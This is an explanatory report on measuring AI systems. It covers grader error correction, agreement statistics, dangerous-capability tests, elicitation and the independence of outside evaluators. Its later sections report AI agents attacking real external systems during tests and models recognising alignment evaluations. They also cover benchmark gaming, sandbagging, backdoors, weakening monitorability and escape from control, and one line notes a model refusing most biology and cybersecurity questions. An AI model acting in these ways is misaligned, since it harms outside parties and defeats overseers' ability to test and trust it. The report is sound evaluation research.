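Suppose a grader marks 80 of 1,000 answers as dangerous, an observed rate of 8%. On answers that experts had already judged, it caught 90% of the dangerous ones and passed 95% of the safe ones. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%, which means about 35 of the answers were dangerous. Of the 80 answers the grader marked, about 32 were dangerous and 48 were false alarms.

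The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the grader had marked only 4% of the answers, the formula would give a negative rate. Specificity is also an estimate. If it came from 190 correct decisions on 200 safe answers, its 95% interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. That range would be wider if it included chance variation in which 1,000 answers were tested.

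The formula also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new answers as on those the experts judged. A grader checked on short answers in standard English may be less accurate on long answers or other dialects. With only 80 marked answers, it would be safer to have people read all of them and a random sample of the other 920.

An evaluation that finds no failures in n trials should still report the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches only half of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

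### How well graders agree

When checking a grader against people, the percentage of answers on which they agree can mislead. Two graders that each mark 5% of answers as dangerous at random will agree on about 90% of all answers, nearly always because both passed them. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

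*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Caban picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. To check the classification, Caban had three AI models repeat it independently. They agreed well with Caban and one another on which measure each paper reported (0.834 on a similar scale), but much less on whether papers had used measures properly (0.549). Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

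One study that Caban cites compared several automatic graders with two people. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single AI grader reached 0.567 and a panel of three AI graders reached 0.432, so adding graders evidently does not guarantee improvement. A program that searched answers for expected words reached 0.049, barely better than chance.

Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for scoring that determines deployment or legal compliance, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.67 for exploratory work. The two people in that study would meet the 0.80 minimum, but the best automatic grader would fall below 0.67. The cutoffs are conventions, but it seems reasonable to require more agreement when more depends on the result.

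Human experts sometimes disagree too. When three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, their agreement score was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Caban argues for defining the concept better rather than lowering the standard. Until the concept is better defined, an AI grader has no reliable human judgment to match.

A fixed rule avoids disagreement, but it can be wrong every time. In Caban's example, a rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." On a benchmark of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

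### Simulated users

Tests of customer-service agents often use an AI model to play the customer. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

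For comparison, the margin of error for a success rate based on 1,000 independent conversations is at most about 3 percentage points. An evaluator who reported only that margin would omit a possibly larger source of error, which running more simulated conversations would not reduce.

The simulations were also less accurate for some groups than others. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator can measure these gaps by running some of the same tasks with real users, and needs to do so separately for each group the claim covers.

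### Fixing the measures in advance

Every calculation so far assumes that the evaluator reports the test result whatever it is. Suppose the fraud tool's company tries 20 versions of its prompt, each on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases, and all of them are really 95% accurate. Luck alone will make the best result about 96.3%. With 200 cases per version, it will be nearly 98%. If the company reports only the best result, the confidence interval will look normal, but a retest would probably give about 95%.

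Pass marks have the same weakness. A product with an even chance of passing a test has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Anyone relying on a pass therefore needs to know how many attempts there were.

If the chatbot fails one of the 6,000 tests and the company fixes the error, rerunning all 6,000 is a sensible way to check the repair. But a clean result no longer supports a bound of 1 in 2,000, because the company has adjusted the chatbot to pass those particular tests. To support that bound, the company needs to test the repaired chatbot on new questions.

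The remedy is to decide in advance which error rates to report, at which cutoff and for which groups, and also how many cases to test, how to grade them and what counts as a pass. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, set a 20% margin for interval cancers before seeing the results. For the fraud tool, the agency might require the upper end of the 95% interval for each group's false positive rate to be below 12%. The tool would then fail for foreign nationals, whose rate was 9% with an interval reaching 14%.

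A *power analysis* calculates how large a test needs to be to have a good chance of showing what it is meant to show. If the true rate is 9%, the company would need about 850 honest foreign nationals in the sample to have an 80% chance of meeting the agency's requirement. It is much better to calculate this before the test than to argue afterwards about whether 200 were enough.

Some decisions are hard to make in advance. An evaluator who wants to find the limits of a model's ability has to experiment with prompts, and a scoring guide may need changes once real answers come in. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, allows such changes but asks evaluators to document each one, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The evaluator can also adjust the prompts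 and scoring guide on one set of cases and save another for the final test.

The network's guidance asks evaluators to define a test's purpose and what it measures before running it, and to check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft for voluntary use that NIST issued in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March, and the network was still citing the draft in July. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In November it published a draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", with comments due by February 22.

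An outside body can also make some of these choices instead of the developer. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a program that NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data that developers cannot see, with common metrics and scoring. The benefit agency could do something similar by withholding a random sample of decided applications from the company and running the tool on them under its own rules. It would need to replace the sample from time to time, because each round of results gives the company another chance to adjust the tool to those files.

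## Tests for dangerous capabilities and what a negative result shows

The benefit agency wants to know how often its tools make mistakes. For the most powerful general-purpose models, developers and governments also ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe or help somebody cause one. Evaluators cannot let a model attempt a real catastrophe, so they use a substitute test and hope the model fails it.

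### From a feared harm to a test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Describe a route by which the model could cause harm.
2. Design a substitute task (a *proxy task*) that shows whether the model could take that route.
3. Try to make the model perform the task.
4. If it succeeds, act, for example by holding back the release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

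Suppose the worry is that a criminal with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Evaluators build a practice network that resembles a hospital's and ask the model to reach a particular file. They give it suitable software, a time limit and several attempts. If the model reaches the file, the developer might delay the release or add a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking.

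Some tests also involve people. In an *uplift* study, evaluators compare how well people do at a task with and without the model's help.

### Why failure is harder to interpret than success

If the model reaches the file, it can do so with those tools on that network, but the result does not show that it could break into a hospital, where staff might notice the intrusion.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time. It may also be bad at the tested task but good at another that leads to the same harm. A failure shows that the model cannot break into a hospital only if success at the substitute task is necessary for success at the real one, meaning that any model able to break into the hospital could also reach the file.

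Failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a model is safe than failing a hard one. A model that cannot break into a badly defended practice network is very unlikely to break into a well-defended hospital network. But as models improve, they pass the easy tasks, and evaluators have to use harder ones. Failure at a task as hard as the real one is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have come close to succeeding.

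As models improve, they can outgrow even the hardest available tests, which then no longer show the limits of what they can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR concluded that the 38 tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

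### Three assumptions about existing models

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say three assumptions must hold before a test that finds no dangerous capability counts as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm, the substitute tasks must be valid, and the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability. How defensible each assumption is depends on whether the concern is *misuse*, in which a person uses the model to do harm, or *autonomy*, in which the system does harm that nobody asked for.

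Evaluators testing for misuse need to find only the routes that malicious people could find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify claiming that they have found these routes, with help from experts in the field, though this is harder if the malicious people work for a government with large resources. They think such a claim may be much harder to justify for autonomy, because an AI system may notice routes that no human has thought of.

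Evaluators sometimes miss routes to harm even without such a system. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, and identifies a route to harm that the company had missed.

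A substitute task may also not be a valid test of the real danger. A model that fails to break into a practice network may still be able to persuade a hospital employee to hand over a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the validity of substitute tasks for misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for autonomy, because a system might reach the same end by methods unlike a human's that don't require skill at the substitute task.

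### Elicitation

To elicit a model's full ability, evaluators may rewrite the prompt, supply tools, allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks. They may also use a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. (A model that declines to write a computer virus has not shown that it can't.)

As with attacks on a chatbot, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 tries and a 92% chance in 50. The relevant number of attempts depends on the harm. A criminal breaking into a network can see which attempt worked, so one success in 50 may be enough. Someone who asks for technical instructions 50 times and cannot tell which answer is correct gains much less.

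Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators testing for misuse may be able to justify claiming that they have adequately elicited a model's capabilities if they give themselves an advantage over likely misusers. If experts fail with a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, even after training it further, an amateur using the monitored public version will probably fail too. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases its weights, because attackers can then retrain it and keep trying as methods improve.

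Evaluators testing for autonomy need to get close to the limit of what the model can do, because they can't use what a human attacker could achieve as the standard. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could show that they had reached that point. A model might also underperform on purpose. METR judged this unlikely for OpenAI's GPT-5 in its *Progress Report* (2025), after an AI review of the model's reasoning and written assurances from OpenAI.

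Few developers have published enough for an outsider to judge their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports on 2025 models with the requirements of the European code for general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as tools, repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Google reported 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said it used specially trained versions where relevant, but did not say which tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have used some, but a reader who learns only that one of their models failed a test cannot tell how much effort went into eliciting the capability.

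Thorough elicitation can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of runs used that access to act against real targets outside the test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. The tighter controls may also make a test less like the attack it is supposed to represent.

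### How much a negative result lowers the risk

Evaluators detect a dangerous model only if all three assumptions hold. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous capability, and each assumption holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. The test then detects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the dangerous models. Suppose also that 20% of harmless models succeed at the substitute task because it is easier than the real one. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

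| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the substitute task | 146 | 160 | 306 |
| Fails the substitute task | 54 | 640 | 694 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Among the models that fail the task, 54 of 694 are dangerous, or about 8%. A negative result therefore lowers the risk from 20% to 8%, which is useful but does not come close to ruling out the capability. If each assumption held 99% of the time, the risk after a failed test would be about 1%. About half of the alarms are false in both cases (52% and 45%).

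These figures are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones. The benefit agency can measure its fraud tool's sensitivity on confirmed frauds, but evaluators have no collection of models known to be capable of causing catastrophes to try a test on. They therefore have to argue for each assumption, and a relying party has to judge the arguments.

### Predicting what the next model can do

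Some models may be too dangerous even to create, since someone could steal them or they could escape their developer's control. Developers therefore also look for *precursor* capabilities, which they expect a model to show before it acquires dangerous ones. In the hospital example, evaluators might expect a model to exploit well-known software flaws before it can discover new ones, and treat the first ability as a warning.

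Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts. Four are new, and three carry over from the requirements for existing models: the evaluators must anticipate the next model's routes to harm, choose valid substitute tasks for the precursors, and elicit the precursors fully. They write that a claim to have covered all future routes is not yet justified even for misuse, and that justifying one for autonomy is not feasible.

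| Added assumption | How it could fail | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous ability requires the precursor | A model acquires the dangerous ability without it | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Enough additional training separates the two for evaluators to notice the precursor in time | Both abilities appear in the same training run | Nobody can robustly justify this |
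| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | A developer finds a better training method and does not report it | Possibly feasible if the law requires honest reporting |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | A new method breaks the trend | Forecasters have no track record yet |

Even a warning threshold agreed in advance can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of this ability had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models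 had crossed the early warning threshold. Experts were still debating this in November, which doesn't leave much time to prepare.

### Whether development should stop

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They also want development to halt if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge the assumptions very likely to hold. If the assumptions are not adequately justified, Barnett and Thiergart would still run the tests for information, but would not let anyone use them to argue that a system is safe.

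The case for halting depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. If a developer proceeds on a false assumption, the public may suffer irreversible harm before anyone runs a better test.

The argument against the rule starts from Barnett and Thiergart's own remarks about autonomy. If no developer can currently justify the assumptions, the rule would stop every sufficiently advanced model, whatever its test results. Critics can also always doubt a developer's claim to have considered every route. A developer could spend years improving its tests without the rule ever allowing it to continue.

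In the table, a rule that stops only models that perform the substitute task lets 54 dangerous models through. Stopping every model would catch those 54 but would also stop 640 more harmless models, or about 12 for each additional dangerous one. If the danger is a catastrophe, many people would accept that. But if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, stopping every model would stop nearly 3,000 more harmless models for each additional dangerous one. Stopping harmless models would delay medicines, reduce incomes and prevent research that others could have built on. Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate these losses, and the tests can't be used to determine how common dangerous models are.

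Another objection is that stopping may let a less careful developer take the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic of the company. The critic had objected, among other things, to Anthropic dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. This argument is stronger against one company stopping alone than against Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, which would bind every developer under the same regulator. But it also applies to their proposal if developers in other countries are free to continue.

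None of these objections justifies keeping the assumptions secret. Publishing them has few drawbacks by comparison, except for any details that would help an attacker, and it lets a regulator or insurer see which part of the argument to question. Applying the automatic halt to every kind of model is harder to defend, because it treats a small gap in the evidence the same way as a large one.

### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

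A developer that cannot rule out a capability can also add safeguards, restrict who uses the model or pause part of the work. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI later released Astra.

Anthropic based its safeguards against biological weapons on less certain evidence. Amodei cited "concerning results" in uplift trials and possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. Such trial results don't prove that an amateur could build a weapon with the model's help, but if the company waited for proof, an attack might happen first.

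In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A relying party therefore cannot assume that a crossed threshold means someone measured the ability. The developer should say whether it relied on a measurement or a forecast.

Safeguards have false alarms too. Amodei listed the biological safeguards among the measures that had cost Anthropic most commercially. False alarms also hinder biologists. Claude Fable 5, for example, almost always refused one outside tester's questions on biology and cybersecurity. This does less harm than never releasing the model, and the developer can reduce it by making the filter more accurate.

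Relying on safeguards, however, requires testing them. According to the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters had an eleven-month gap in coverage, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. An insurer that had accepted the filter to make up for an uncertain capability test would have been relying on incomplete protection during those months.

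### When the model suspects a test

Developers also run *alignment evaluations*, which test how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions when it has the chance. Good behavior is the reassuring result, but a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as a caseworker may be more careful with files they know an auditor has planted.

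UK AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In those cases, the evaluation would not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much evidence this removes. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behavior is 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound for that situation is 7.5%. Even that bound may be too low, because the 40 scenarios may differ from the others in ways that affect behavior, and a model may suspect a test without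 mentioning it.

The 96% is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly when it doesn't suspect a test. Its suspicion may not affect what it does, or the model may be just as suspicious in ordinary use. Evaluators can investigate by comparing its behavior in scenarios where it mentioned a test, scenarios where it didn't, and records of real use. Until they do, good behavior in the test supports only a claim about how the model acts when it thinks someone may be watching.

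Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Someone who saw only a transcript of a model attacking a simulated company could not have known whether it would attack a real one.

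Companies report how their models score on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If an insurer required a pass mark on alignment, nobody would yet know how to set it.

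One response is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring, usually by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. But monitoring is becoming less dependable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

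### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has become less confident in its assessments that misalignment risk is minimal. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through unsanctioned actions. METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

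Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. Another is that the company's account of the possible routes to harm is sufficient, which is close to Barnett and Thiergart's assumption of complete coverage. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. It has therefore declared several of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want declared, though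 declaring them does not show that they are justified.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered that question for METR in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

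They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both findings can be true, because an unreliable method can still reach the right answer. If Anthropic would probably have reported a low risk even when the risk was high, its report adds little to what a reader could infer from the models' limited capabilities. But those limits are the part of the argument most likely to stop being true. In June, METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks, and developers are working to make the next model more capable. An insurer that accepted the review would have some reason to think the July models were unlikely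 to cause a catastrophe. It would need new evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released after the review and which suspected an alignment evaluation in 96% of UK AISI's cases.

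## Independence, access and disclosure

METR's reviewers judged Anthropic's July models from a report that Anthropic had written, and they saw material that the public version left out. An insurer that reads their review can't repeat the work and will probably never see the unpublished material, so it has to decide how far to trust the reviewers.

### Who controls the evaluation

The company behind the fraud tool chose the 1,000 test cases, ran the test, paid for it and decided whether to publish the result. Each of these roles can distort the evidence even if nobody lies. A company may choose files its tool handles well, and it will probably look harder for mistakes in a disappointing score than in a good one. It would also have been very unlikely to advertise the result if the tool had classified only 700 cases correctly.

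An outside laboratory takes over running the test, but the company may keep the other powers, so a relying party should ask about each one. Payment matters partly because a laboratory that wants the next contract has a reason to please the client. (A certifier that earns more when an insurer sells more policies has a similar conflict.)

A provider's own tests are still useful, because the provider knows the system best and can test it early and often. Outside tests funded by the provider vary in how independent they are. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind paid outside organizations to test Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them choose their methods. But it did not name them, and its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so readers of those reports are mostly relying on Google.

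Government testers have no product to sell. In 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes each ran independent tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). But government testers may depend on the developer for access, and a government may want its own AI industry to succeed. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with an academy under China's industry ministry.

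An audit checks a claim, or a company's conduct, against a stated standard, and it may involve no new tests. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposes a similar role for outside evaluators. They would try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries.

Shelving a bad report leaves the published reports as reliable as before, but editing it makes clean reports less reliable. Suppose 100 companies each hire a laboratory to test a fraud-detection tool. Twenty of the tools have a serious fault, and the laboratories find 16 of those faults and raise no false alarms. If every report is published, 84 tools get clean reports, and 4 of those tools (5%) are faulty. If the companies shelve the 16 bad reports, a clean report is still wrong only 5% of the time, and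 a buyer who knows that all 100 tests took place can guess why 16 companies published nothing. If those companies instead cut the damaging passages and publish the rest, all 100 reports look clean, 20% of the tools are faulty, and buyers can't use the reports to tell which ones.

Announcing a test before anyone knows the result protects readers against the company shelving the results. The laboratory also needs the right to say whether the company removed anything important from the report, because the announcement doesn't protect readers against editing.

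### Three levels of access

An independent evaluator may still have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

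| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Evaluators send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusal training or filters | They can also train the model on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | They can also inspect and change the model's internal workings |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, the sensitive subjects in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
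| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What it supports | Basic assurance, and proof of any failure found | A better estimate of the model's full ability and of how well safeguards resist attack | The most accurate assessment, including checks for hidden abilities |

At Level 1, evaluators can find a rare dangerous answer only by asking repeatedly until it appears. If a model would give a particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. At Level 2, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to produce a specific wording of that instruction, but only for wordings the evaluator thinks of.

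Some problems are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, such as a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. At Level 3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs of these problems, or signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators having this access to a closed commercial model as of January 2026. Even with this access, an evaluator could not prove that a capability is absent, because the methods for reading a model's internal workings can also miss things.

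Time limits what evaluators can do at any level. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and will mostly find obvious problems. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their access fell short of Level 1 whatever else Anthropic gave them. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI reported giving more than five weeks but did not name the evaluators. A drawback of longer access is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

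Companies worry that deeper access will leak secrets. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may work out the model's size and design, and a list of weaknesses in its filters would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues still consider Level 2 feasible, because the model can stay on the company's servers and evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even complete access to a model shows little about how its developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside the developer long before release, and that they depend on factors such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every use of the model. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, each promised to give outside evaluators access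 like an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

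OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Fixed pilots, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
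| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but approves of the assessors and their projects.

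A narrow scope is sometimes appropriate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a specific question, how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, and six weeks may be enough to answer it. But assessors who find something worrying outside their subject may be unable to pursue it, and a company that helps set the scope can keep them away from its weakest areas. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

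Delaying publication is also defensible up to a point. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so when an insurer has to decide whether to renew a policy while the finding is still secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, goes well beyond OpenAI's fixed pilots. It recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns.

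Amodei compared Anthropic's arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but these criteria wouldn't rule out social ties.

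The point about authority seems the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR did call Anthropic's risk report inadequate, which is some evidence that the ties haven't kept METR from criticizing the company. Access can be useful even without authority. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A relying party can reasonably treat METR as a well-informed critic, but not as a regulator.

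### When the decisive evidence is secret

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that it had exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3, and readers could not tell from it which was closer.

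METR's later assessment, in November, put recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, so they may not have been unanimous. The public received little of the evidence. An outsider can infer that a competent group saw it and mostly found it convincing, but can't check the calculation, judge how close the decision was, or tell whether other experts would agree.

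The redactions are weak evidence either way, because a company may hide a figure that is embarrassing or one that competitors would want. Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as one of its reasons for withholding information about computing power and training.

A reviewer can reduce the uncertainty by describing what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If the statement is true, readers need not worry that a hidden passage reverses the conclusion. Such a statement would solve the problem of the 16 edited reports in the fraud-tool example, as long as the laboratories could refuse to sign it.

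For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also received both the full and the redacted drafts, so they could compare them. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, which lets an outside expert check the others. METR (2026) also published both the original and updated versions of that review, with an appendix on how they differ. These practices require the company to reveal very little confidential information, and an insurer could ask for all of them before accepting a confidential review.

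### What a report has to disclose

Another expert can judge an evaluation only if the report describes it in enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should state | Why it matters |
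|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The feared harm, who might cause it, a sample question and answer, and which scores would count for or against the capability | Without these, a score of 60% could be alarming or reassuring |
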